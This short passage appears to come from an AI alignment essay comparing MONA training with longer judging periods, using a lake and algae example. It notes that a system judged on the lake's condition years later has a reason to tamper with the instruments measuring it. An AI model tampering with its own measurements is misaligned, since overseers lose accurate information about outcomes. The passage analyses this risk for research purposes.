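MONA and longer judging periods fail in different ways. A system judged on the lake's condition in year fifteen has a reason to tamper with the instruments that measure it. Training with MONA removes that reason but relies on the overseer's approval today. Debate and AI assistants could make that approval better informed, but the overseer would still have to foresee the algae.
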